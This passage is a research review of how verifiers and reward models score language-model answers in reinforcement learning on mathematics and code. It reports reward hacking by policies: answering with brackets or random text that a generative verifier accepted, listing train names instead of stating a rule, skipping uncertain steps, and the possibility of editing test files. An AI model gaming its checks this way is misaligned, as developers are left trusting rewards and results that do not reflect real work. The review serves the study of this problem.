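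*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured how common such mistakes are by rewriting 4,990 correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and running four widely used verifiers on the results. Each verifier should have accepted every version in a format it claims to handle, but acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two settings of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library disagreed on half of the pairs. In the default setting, 93% of the mistakes came from spaces and punctuation, such as a period after the answer. Policies do not write all these versions equally often, so the rates do not carry over directly to training.

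One of the four verifiers also accepted wrong answers. It allowed an error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one if the correct number was 10,000 or more, and none if the number was smaller. This flaw would be hard for a policy to exploit, because it would have to come very close to the right answer first.

A policy can sometimes adapt to a false negative. Suppose it writes eight answers to the island question. Two give the correct fraction, two give the correct decimal and four are wrong. The rule rewards only the fractions, so the policy learns to write fractions instead of decimals, which does little harm. But if every right answer takes a form that the rule rejects, the policy learns nothing from the question.

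### Adding a language model

Model-based verifiers are generative if they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and discriminative if they give only the verdict. A hybrid verifier applies the rules first, then uses a language model to check the answers that the rules reject. It therefore accepts every answer the rules accept, plus any others the model accepts, some of which may be wrong.

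Models used alone tend to be too lenient. On 500 test problems in the study with the island example, the rules rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave credit for an answer that contained only part of the required set. However, Gupta and Joshi report that one mathematics reward model showed the opposite tendency, accepting only 2% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of right ones.

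### Accuracy on fixed answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rule-based and model-based verifiers first on a fixed set of answers and then as training rewards. For the fixed set, they collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o judge whether each matched the answer key. Two people also judged 1,000 of the responses and agreed with GPT-4o almost completely.

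Huang and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts (one minus the false-negative rate). On answers from a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, three rule-based verifiers had a precision of at least 99%. Their recall was 92–95% on the easiest dataset and 78–88% on the hardest, where the simplest verifier, which mainly compares strings, had the lowest recall. On general science questions, where answers vary more in form, recall was 35–58%.

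Recall also depended on which model wrote the answers. Hugging Face's verifier had an average recall of 92% on answers from two strong reasoning models and much higher recall on answers from two weaker models. The stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are harder for rules to match. A rule-based reward may therefore become less accurate as the policy improves.

On one dataset, DeepscaleR, Hugging Face's rules accepted 93.5% of right answers. The hybrid added a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, not trained for verification, which recognized half of the rest. This raised recall to 96.8% but lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%. Used alone, the same model had a recall of only 77.4%, which Huang and colleagues attribute to small models overthinking easy comparisons.

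### The verifiers as training rewards

For the training experiments, Huang and colleagues started every arm from Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model that had not gone through supervised fine-tuning, and trained it with GRPO. Within each dataset, only the verifier differed. One arm used Hugging Face's rules alone. The others used hybrids, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecked the answers that the rules rejected. That model was one of three:

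- the reasoning model from the fixed-answer test, with no further training;
- general-verifier, a published model that other researchers had fine-tuned for verification;
- a version of the reasoning model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned for verification themselves.

| Training data | Before training | Rules only | Untrained model added | general-verifier added | Own fine-tuned verifier added |
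|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | – | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | – | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The first two rows give average scores on six mathematics tests, and the last row gives scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On DeepscaleR, adding the untrained model raised the average by 2.3 points and lengthened training by about a quarter. More than a third of that gain comes from one test, AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But general-verifier also beat the rules on all three datasets, by 1.9 to 3.6 points, and its lead was largest on the science questions, where the rules had the lowest recall. Gupta and Joshi review another experiment, in which correcting the false negatives of a rule-based reward raised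 the policy's score from 51.82 to 54.46.

Each figure in the table comes from the best checkpoint of its run, so the 55.6 for the fine-tuned verifier does not reflect what happened after that checkpoint.

### Symbols and gibberish

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their verifier on about 20,000 of the reasoning model's own verdicts, keeping only those that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that the rules had rejected, this raised the verifier's recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

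Training with this verifier on DeepscaleR looked normal for about 450 iterations, and then the training reward jumped. To see whether the policy had improved, the researchers had GPT-4o recheck the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The resulting oracle reward fell steeply, and the policy's scores on the mathematics tests collapsed. The training and oracle rewards diverged sooner on the other two datasets, at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on the science questions.

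The policy had started answering with single symbols, such as an opening bracket, or with long strings of random characters. In one case the key was 0.3 and the policy answered with only a bracket. In its written reasoning, the verifier treated the answer as {0.3}, the set containing only 0.3, and concluded that it was equivalent to the key. It had apparently filled in the missing number from the key. This mistake was possible because the prompt included the key, though having the key should make verification easier.

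The hybrid's rules gave no protection. They rejected the symbols and the random text, but the hybrid sends every rejected answer to the language model, whose verdict decided the reward.

### Why accuracy did not predict resistance

The accuracy test measured how well a verifier distinguishes right from wrong answers written by models that were trying to solve the problem. Answers made of brackets or random characters rarely appear in such a test, so a verifier can accept them and still score almost as well. The fine-tuning examples had the same gap because they also came from a strong model's genuine attempts. A policy in training can produce other kinds of output, and it can earn reward without solving the problem if it finds just one kind of nonsense that the verifier often accepts.

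Huang and colleagues therefore measured how often each verifier accepted invalid answers. They paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of invalid answer, including symbols, random text and statements addressed to the verifier. The table shows the average acceptance rates alongside the results of the earlier accuracy test and the outcome of training on DeepscaleR.

| Verifier | Recall on answers the rules rejected | Invalid answers accepted | Gaming in training |
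|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained reasoning model | 49% | 12.3% | Not seen |
| Own fine-tuned verifier | 62% | 18.8% | From about iteration 450 |
| general-verifier | 86% | 7.7% | Not reported |
| xVerify, 3 billion (discriminative) | 78% | 0.4% | Not seen |

Of the four verifiers, the policy gamed only the one that accepted the most invalid answers. The accuracy test would have picked out the untrained model instead, because it had the lowest recall and precision, though four verifiers are too few to establish a rule. Larger general-purpose models accepted fewer invalid answers on average, but they still accepted some kinds. Models specialized in mathematics did worse than general-purpose ones of the same size.

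The reason the policy did not exploit the untrained model is less clear, since that model accepted about one invalid answer in eight. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to find the weakness. Another possibility is that the tricks earned too little reward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that the planted "python" flaw ruined training when it always worked. When it worked 80% of the time, training slowed a great deal but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the policy no longer exploited it.

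If a trick fools a verifier five times in ten, a policy that solves a problem eight times in ten would lower its reward by using it, but a policy that solves the problem one time in ten would raise its reward fivefold. A verifier that can sometimes be fooled may therefore be safe on easy problems and unsafe on hard ones. This would fit the finding by Lyu and colleagues that their policy gamed judges on problems it could rarely solve.

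To test the discriminative design in training, Huang and colleagues ran the 3-billion-parameter xVerify model after the rules and trained the same policy on DeepscaleR. The training and oracle rewards were both about 0.55 at step 550 and differed by less than 0.004 at every listed checkpoint. The policy's score on AIME 2024 rose from 6.9 at step 50 to 21.7 at step 550, slightly above the 20.4 it reached with the untrained model. The run continued about 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned verifier had failed.

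Huang and colleagues give two reasons why discriminative verifiers may be harder to game. First, they write no text before giving a verdict, whereas a generative verifier does, and a strange answer can steer that text in the wrong direction, as with the bracket. Second, their training focuses on telling right answers from wrong ones, which may teach them to ignore everything else.

The experiment does not isolate these causes. xVerify came from other developers, who trained it on other data, and the 3-billion-parameter version was larger and more accurate than the fine-tuned verifier. Size probably does not explain why xVerify rejects nonsense, because a 0.5-billion-parameter version accepted only 0.1% of the invalid answers, with the same 62% recall as the fine-tuned verifier. Separating the effects of design and training data would require training two verifiers on the same examples, one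 with written reasoning and one without.

### Answers that are hard to match

Most DeepscaleR answers are numbers or short expressions, which favours answer-matching rules. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Principia Collection, a dataset of 248,748 problems in which every answer is an equation, inequality, interval, set, matrix or piecewise function. Such answers can be written in many more equivalent forms. In one of the paper's examples, the key was −4ni and a model answered −4in. Math-Verify rejected the answer because the symbols were in a different order and the key's i was in a different typeface.

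The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on either DeepscaleR or the Principia Collection, using one of three verifiers in each run. The largest verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, was not specially trained for verification. The table gives average scores across mathematics and science tests. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 13.31 before training.

| Verifier | Trained on DeepscaleR | Trained on the Principia Collection |
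|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45 | 31.80 |

On DeepscaleR, the best and worst verifiers were less than two points apart. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap on the same dataset with a different policy. On the Principia Collection, training with answer-matching rules improved the policy by three points, while training with general-verifier left it worse than at the start.

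Training with the weak verifiers also damaged skills the policy already had. On AIME 2024, where every answer is a number, the policy scored 12.5 before training. After training on the Principia Collection, it scored 22.7 with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, 5.5 with the answer-matching rules and 0.4 with general-verifier.

An accuracy test would not have predicted that general-verifier would do worse than the rules. The researchers took 168 answers on which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed and had people decide which was right. General-verifier agreed with the people on 83% of these answers and Math-Verify on only 6%. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious harm in training. Huang and colleagues had found general-verifier useful on simpler answers, where it ran after a set of rules. It is unclear from the scores alone whether the policy learned to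 game general-verifier on the Principia Collection or only learned from its wrong verdicts.

The claim that rules almost never accept a wrong answer does not hold for the same 168 answers. The reported precision and recall imply that Math-Verify wrongly rejected 70 of them and wrongly accepted 88. The researchers deliberately sampled equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement, so the counts do not measure how often either mistake occurs. But rules do make both mistakes on complicated answers, and the 99% precision figure comes from simpler data.

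GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage in this comparison because it also produced the answer key, which was the majority answer among eight it wrote for each problem. A verifier may more easily recognize equivalents of an answer it would have written itself. The AIME 2024 answer key did not come from the verifier, so the policy's improvement there is better evidence that the larger model was a better source of reward.

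### What developers have chosen

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used only rules to reward its reasoning models on mathematics, code and logic. The rules checked the final answer or ran tests, with a further reward for using the required format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because it had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, whether they score the final outcome or the process. It also said that retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates training.

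DeepSeek still used learned reward models for general requests, which rules cannot check. It added them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking. These observations come from a developer's own training, without matched comparison runs, and concern reward models more than verifiers that compare an answer with a key. Shortly before, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek had used rules wherever they could check the answer, on the grounds that rules resist manipulation, and a reward model to match free-form answers to the key.

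Later developers went back to using models to check the answers that rules miss. *CompassVerifier* (2025) presents a family of fine-tuned verifiers that can label an answer right, wrong or invalid. The invalid label covers responses that are cut off or repeat themselves, which the researchers consider especially open to reward hacking. In the developers' own test, policies trained with these verifiers scored higher than policies trained with Math-Verify.

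The company Prime Intellect then used one of them to train a much larger model. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a hybrid in which Math-Verify checks each mathematical answer first. The 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier then rechecks every answer marked wrong, because rules alone had rejected too many correct answers. As in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, nonsense answers that the rules reject still go to a language model, so the system's resistance to them depends on that model.

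## Final-answer rewards compared with rewards for reasoning steps

A verifier that matches answers perfectly can still reward a bad solution because it doesn't check the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one mathematics policy on rewards for final answers and on rewards for steps, then had people check the reasoning behind its correct answers.

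### Three rewards for one policy

The DeepMind researchers used GSM8K and made two starting policies from a 70-billion-parameter language model. The prompted policy had five worked examples in its prompt and no further training. They trained the imitation policy to copy the dataset's human-written solutions.

In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy wrote 96 candidates, a reward decided which to keep, and the policy learned to imitate those. The researchers ran five rounds and kept the policy with the lowest final-answer error on the test problems, which flatters every arm a little. They compared three rewards:

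- a program that kept solutions whose final number matched the answer key;
- a reward model trained to predict, after each step, whether the solution would reach the right answer, which picked the best of 96 whole solutions;
- a reward model trained on human marks to predict whether all the steps so far were correct, which picked the best of 96 candidates for each next step.

Step labels take far more work to collect than final answers. A final answer is one to four tokens per question, while a written solution takes hundreds. For the step labels, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, which gave 9,856 labeled steps. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test, and the researchers later discarded about a fifth of the data because some of the 21 disagreed too often with the others.

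Uesato and colleagues measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of test problems with a wrong final number. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which raters found at least one wrong step. Two raters checked 200 correct answers per model. The table gives the average of their trace error rates, with a range from the rate counting only mistakes both raters found to the rate counting mistakes either one found.

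At test time the policy also wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Starting policy | Training reward | Choice of test solution | Trace error (%) | Final-answer error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Final answer | Vote | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 |
| Imitation | None | Vote | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 |
| Imitation | Final answer | Vote | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) | 20.2 |
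| Prompted | Final answer | Answer-trained model | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| Prompted | Answer-trained model | Answer-trained model | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| Imitation | None | Answer-trained model | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| Imitation | None | Step-trained model | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 14.1 |
| Imitation | Final answer | Answer-trained model | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 14.2 |
| Imitation | Answer-trained model | Answer-trained model | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
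| Imitation | Step-trained model | Step-trained model | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

### Similar answers, different reasoning

The first two rows differ by about one point in final-answer error, but the policy trained only on final answers made reasoning errors in 19.8% of its solutions with correct final answers, compared with 11.4% for the policy that imitated people. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The policy worked out 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied by 2 to reach the correct answer of 12.

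Sound reasoning steps also helped identify which answers to trust. When the system could skip the 30% of questions on which its reward model was least confident, final-answer error fell by a factor of about five for the imitation policy and three for the prompted policy trained on final answers.

The last three rows use the same starting policy and differ only in the reward and its matching selector. Their trace errors of 3.7%, 3.4% and 3.8% are within 0.4 percentage points of each other. The rewards themselves are harder to compare because a reward model chose the test solutions in all three rows, and this selection alone had cut the imitation policy's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. The paper reports no trace error without selection for the policies trained on reward models, so its results can't show whether step rewards improved the policy's own reasoning.

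The choice of reward mattered more for the prompted policy. Replacing the answer-checking program with the answer-trained model cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% and also lowered final-answer error. Neither arm used step labels, and the researchers did not train the prompted policy with the step-trained reward model. The policy did not learn to exploit the reward models, possibly because choosing the best of 96 solutions for a few rounds is fairly light optimization.

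The raters' judgments were noisy. They agreed on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were sound, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers printed five randomly chosen trace errors and thought one was a correct solution that a rater had marked down for a blank line.

### Why a model trained on answers tracked the steps

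The reward model trained on final answers agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the labels it was trained on, which record whether the solution ended in the right answer. Some of this gap would arise with any such model, because a correct first step gets a bad answer label if the policy makes a mistake later, and the first step alone doesn't show whether it will.

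But the pattern also held on the last step alone, where the two labels differ only if a right answer follows a wrong step. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognizing correct steps was easier for the model than working out the answer and comparing it. In school mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to the right number, so judging the steps predicts the answer well. They expect a weaker link in other domains, where a bad step can improve the outcome. For example, an assistant might manipulate a user into reporting satisfaction.

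### Unsound solutions in later experiments

On competition problems, a policy has more ways to reach a right answer through unsound reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a human check of answers to 146 olympiad-style problems. Of the 117 correct answers, 49.6% had sound reasoning. The check covers finished models, so it cannot show how their rewards affected the reasoning.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model to look for invalid steps in solutions with correct final answers. They found such steps in 20–40% of these solutions from three starting policies before training. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on final answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct solutions with invalid steps stayed at around 30%. These shares depend on the judge, since many of the models they tested as judges counted trivial matters,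 such as an unsimplified fraction, as errors.

In another arm, Ding and colleagues gave solutions with a correct answer but flawed reasoning the same reward as wrong ones. The policy improved more slowly at first, then overtook the one trained on final answers alone. They concluded that rewarding such solutions helps a weak policy get started but holds back a stronger one. Their final method gives 1 to a correct solution with sound reasoning, 0 to one with a correct answer but flawed reasoning, and −1 to a wrong one.

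*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the flaws into six types. One is numerical coincidence, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Another is the miracle step, where a failing derivation suddenly produces the right result. To see where miracle steps come from, the researchers made the policy answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This suggests that the policy partly remembered answers from its earlier training, though the evidence is a correlation.

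They then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with rewards based either on the final answer or on a reward model's score of the whole solution against a rubric for that problem, keeping all other settings the same. On AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the policy trained on final answers reached the correct answer on 57.9% of problems but did so with sound reasoning on only 26.7%. The rubric-trained policy reached the correct answer on 83.9% and did so with sound reasoning on 62.6%. Solutions with miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while solutions with harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, an increase the researchers attribute to longer derivations.

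Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the reward model and judged soundness in the final test. A human check found no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric-trained policy. The researchers acknowledge that the gain may come from Gemini's skill as much as from rewarding the reasoning.

### Gaming a reward for steps

Rewards for steps also have flaws. Ding and colleagues also tried rewarding the policy for the proportion of steps that were correct before the first error. The policy learned to skip steps it was uncertain about, and its early gains stalled.

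Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used a program instead of a judge to reward a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The reward was the share of the policy's steps whose numbers matched a reference solution, minus a penalty for solutions much longer than the reference. This policy answered 63.7% of GSM8K test problems correctly, compared with 53.8% for a policy rewarded only for final answers.

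According to the paper's abstract, the step reward also led to more valid reasoning, but the paper's table shows the reverse. On 45 questions, the reasoning was valid in 22% of solutions with the step reward and 40% with the final-answer reward. With the step reward, 64% of steps matched the reference, compared with 77% with the final-answer reward, and the solutions strayed further from the reference length. A mixture of nine parts step reward to one part final-answer reward produced valid reasoning in 60% of solutions. With one tiny model and 45 questions, these figures are weak evidence about which reward is best, but they give no sign that the higher accuracy came from better reasoning.

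### Lists in place of rules

In mathematics, people or a strong model have to judge whether the reasoning is sound, but *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* uses a task on which a program can check this. The prompt describes trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule that captures the pattern, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The ordinary verifier checks only the labels, so it also accepts a plain list of the eastbound trains.

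To catch such lists, the researchers check the same output against an equivalent task in which every train and car has a new name but the colours, lengths and other features are unchanged. The red-car rule still works, but a list that names "train0" matches nothing. An output counts as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. The method needs only the output, so it works on models whose internals are secret. However, it detects only shortcuts that depend on names. A rule that picked out each train by its unique combination of features would pass both checks without stating a general pattern.

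The researchers gave each model 1,000 tasks in four levels of difficulty.

| Model | Trained with verifiable rewards | Shortcuts | Hardest tasks solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | Presumed | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumed | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumed | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumed | 368 | 3% |
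| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion | Yes | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo 3, 32 and 7 billion | Yes | 0 | 0–2% |
| Ministral 3, three sizes | No | 0 | 2–7% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three other chat models | Presumed not | 0 | 0–14% |

Shortcuts were concentrated in the harder tasks and increased with the amount of reasoning. Some were undisguised lists, while others were written as a rule that made a train eastbound if it had any one of several cars identified by name. The researchers see this second form as a sign of concealment, but the prompt asked for a rule, so a model could also produce it because it had learned to follow the format.

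The comparison between models supports a weaker conclusion than the paper draws. Two OLMo 3 models trained with verifiable rewards produced no shortcuts, although OLMo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning in the same set-up, produced a few. The researchers also had to guess how OpenAI trained its models.

A training experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier between them. With the ordinary verifier, the reward and the score on the renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. Then the reward kept climbing while the score on the renamed tasks levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. With the renamed tasks as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. There was one run per verifier, but the gap opened late and sharply, which is hard to explain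 as a habit the model already had.

### Gaming or an unrewarded quality

The unsound mathematical solutions count as false positives under some gold measures a developer might choose but not others, so it helps to ask whether the flaw led to reward that honest work would not have received.

The remark about two days in a day didn't raise the reward, since a sensible sentence with the same sum would have scored the same. The steady 30% share of flawed solutions among correct answers that Ding and colleagues found also suggests that training more likely left these flaws in place than taught them. Flawed solutions still contribute to the reward, though. If a hypothetical policy improves from 20 to 50 correct answers in 100, and 30% of the correct answers have flawed solutions both before and after, then flawed solutions rise from 6 to 15 and supply 9 of the 30 extra rewards.

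Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, provide the best support for the milder reading. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with rewards for final answers on 40 puzzle-like tasks. To test whether its written reasoning affected its answers, they cut the text off at successive points and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. The reasoning came to matter less on 19 tasks. A second model also tried to infer the answer from the reasoning, with and without seeing the question, and on 17 tasks the reasoning became less adequate on its own. Where both measures ended up low, a copy trained to answer immediately did about as well. Reasoning did not help the policy on those tasks, so the reward did not encourage it to keep the reasoning clear.

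The train lists, by contrast, are clearly gaming. The prompt asked for a general pattern, but the lists earned reward on tasks the policy could not otherwise solve, and they spread during training until a better verifier stopped rewarding them. Miracle steps are less clear-cut, but they are closer to the lists than to careless wording, because a remembered answer earns reward that the failed derivation would not.

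Reasoning does not always get worse when training rewards only the final answer. Yu and colleagues studied eight tasks where the model's reasoning had come to have almost no effect on its answers. After they trained the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model, its reasoning became clearer and affected its answers more under the same final-answer reward. In the DeepMind experiment, the imitation policy kept most of its sound reasoning when the researchers rewarded only its final answers.

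## Test execution, learned reward models and stronger tests in code generation

A verifier for code runs the program on a set of tests instead of comparing it with an answer key, because many different programs can solve the same problem. Each test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should return. In most experiments the policy gets a reward of 1 if its program passes every test and 0 otherwise, though some developers reward the share of tests passed.

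Passing the tests shows only that a program works on the inputs tested. Suppose an exercise asks for a function that decides whether a number is prime, and the tests use 7, 8 and 13. A program that only checks whether the number is odd passes all three, although it gives the wrong result for 9. A hundred varied tests would almost certainly expose the error. Tests can also be wrong and reject correct programs, and a policy that can edit the test file can make any program pass.

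### Reward models trained on test results

Some training problems come with only a few tests, so passing them is weak evidence that a program works. DeepSeek therefore trained a reward model on the test results and used its scores as the reward instead. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares the two rewards on DeepSeek's own sets of LeetCode programming problems. The policy trained on the reward model's scores did clearly better, and DeepSeek used the reward model in all its later experiments for that release. The paper plots the policies' scores without listing them and does not measure how often either reward accepted a wrong program.

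A model trained on test results can be a better reward than the results themselves. DeepSeek's explanation is that the reward model is more robust and generalizes better. In the example above, it might give the odd-number program a low score because similar shortcuts had failed on problems with more tests. But DeepSeek did not test this explanation, and by the time of DeepSeek-R1 it was rewarding code by running tests again.

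In a fuller comparison, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (*CodeScaler*, 2026) used GRPO to train two Qwen3 base models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 24,000 programming problems with carefully checked tests. One arm received its reward from the tests. The others used learned reward models: SkyworkRM, a general-purpose model; AceCodeRM, which another group built for code; and the paper's own model, CodeScaler.

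To train CodeScaler, the researchers first trained the smaller policy on test results and kept the programs it wrote during training. They paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one, and added programs written for a different problem as bad examples. CodeScaler can score a program without running it, but it learned from test results what a good program looks like.

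A reward model may give a high score to broken code that would fail when run. Zhu and colleagues therefore checked that each response contained a single block of code with valid syntax, and gave a reward of 0 to those that didn't. The other responses earned ln(1 + e^z), where z is CodeScaler's raw score. This is always positive, so even a raw score of −2 gives a reward of 0.13, which is more than invalid code earns.

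The table shows the average share of programs that were correct on four sets of programming problems.

| Training reward | 8-billion policy | 14-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| SkyworkRM | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |

Training with CodeScaler produced better policies than training with test rewards, while the two existing reward models produced worse ones. CodeScaler's lead over SkyworkRM comes partly from its syntax check and score conversion. Adding these to SkyworkRM raised the smaller policy's average from 29.3 to about 32.0, and replacing SkyworkRM with CodeScaler raised it to 38.6.

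Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's lead over test-based rewards to its finer scores. A reward model can still rank the programs in a GRPO group when all of them fail the tests, whereas pass-or-fail rewards give no signal. The results fit this explanation better than the idea that CodeScaler's scores are more accurate than weak tests. On two other datasets, whose tests were generated automatically and are probably weaker, its lead was 0.6 to 2.2 points, no larger than the 1.6 to 4.2 points on the carefully checked problems.

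A reward model also inherits the errors of the tests that labeled its training data. A policy trained with a version of CodeScaler that had learned from one of the automatically tested datasets solved 11.6% of a set of Codeforces contest problems, while a policy trained with the original CodeScaler solved 16.0%. Developers still need good tests for the reward model's training data, but not for every problem the policy trains on.

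CodeScaler lets developers add training problems that have no tests. The researchers generated 20,000 new problems and used CodeScaler to train the smaller policy on all 44,000, which raised its average to 39.6. They report a gain of 14.6 points over the untrained model, but the original 24,000 problems alone had already raised it by 13.6.

It is less clear whether the policy gamed CodeScaler. The final scores come from running programs on separate problems, so the improvement is real, but the main text does not report how many wrong programs CodeScaler rewarded as training went on. On programs from a run trained with test execution, CodeScaler scored a correct program above a wrong one 87.9% of the time. The highest-scoring program in a group was correct 79.8% of the time, so a wrong program would have received the largest reward in about one group in five. Those programs came from the kind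 of run that supplied CodeScaler's training data, and a policy trained against CodeScaler may write different ones.

Training with the other reward models failed on the larger set of problems. With SkyworkRM, the policy's responses grew extremely long and the reward fell sharply. The drop in reward suggests unstable training rather than gaming. With AceCodeRM, the policy got steadily worse, which could be gaming, but its scores on test problems aren't enough to tell.

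### The cost of scoring and the hardest programs to judge

Zhu and colleagues report that CodeScaler is about ten times faster than a test-based method at choosing among finished programs, a comparison that does not cover training. CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem to pick the best of eight programs. The test-based method took 3.20 seconds, about two thirds of which went to writing the tests. Running the tests took only about 1.1 seconds, so for a developer who already has tests, CodeScaler would be about three and a half times faster.

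*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) studies verifiers that judge code without running it. The researchers decided against training a policy with each verifier because each would need a separate policy run and scoring would take about 300 milliseconds per program. That figure comes from the CodeScaler work, where it appears to be the time for a whole problem with eight programs. If so, scoring takes closer to 40 milliseconds per program, though the extra policy runs would still require a lot of compute.

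They instead tested whether a verifier could pick the one correct program out of two to five, where guessing would succeed about 32% of the time. They trained the verifiers on easy cases, in which the wrong programs passed at most half of the tests. On new easy problems, the best verifier, with 14 billion parameters, chose correctly 88.0% of the time. When the wrong programs passed 70–90% of the tests, its accuracy fell to 66.8%. Editing the programs so that wrong ones looked better and right ones looked worse reduced accuracy only to 83.7%. A verifier with 1.5 billion parameters scored 49.6%, 40.7% and 41.0% on the same three sets, in that order.

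The verifier was therefore least accurate on programs that are almost correct, and a short list of tests is also likely to miss the errors in these programs. Replacing weak tests with such a verifier might then leave some of the same false positives in place. These accuracy figures cannot show whether a policy would learn to game the verifier, because the fine-tuned mathematics verifier that accepted brackets as answers had also done well on a fixed set of answers.

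### Tests written by a language model

Developers can also have a language model write the missing tests. Writing a test is often easier than solving the problem, because it requires the right output for one input, not a method that works for every input. But a generated test can be wrong or too easy. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked out when a set of such tests is still a useful reward.

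Their analysis assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. Let p be the probability that a generated test is correct, a the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the probability that it passes a wrong test. A correct program then passes a share p of the tests on average, and a wrong program passes p·a + (1 − p)·b. The difference is

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

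If μ is positive, each added test makes a correct program more likely to outscore a wrong one. With p = 0.6, a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, correct programs pass 60% of the tests and wrong ones pass 26%. With p = 0.3, a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, correct programs pass 30% and wrong ones pass 42%, so adding tests makes the ranking worse. The analysis treats the tests as independent, so it would overstate the benefit of extra tests that share a mistake.

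The researchers trained one model to write both programs and tests. A test that accepted every correct program earned more reward the more wrong programs it rejected. If it rejected any correct program, it instead lost reward for each wrong program it accepted. Rewarding tests only for accepting correct programs would have encouraged trivial tests. The method does not need to be given correct solutions, but it still uses human-supplied tests to decide which programs count as correct.

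In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded another policy using only tests generated by the trained model. They report improvements in problem solving competitive with those from trusted tests, but this result does not show how often the policy's wrong programs passed the generated tests.

### Three tests per exercise or a hundred

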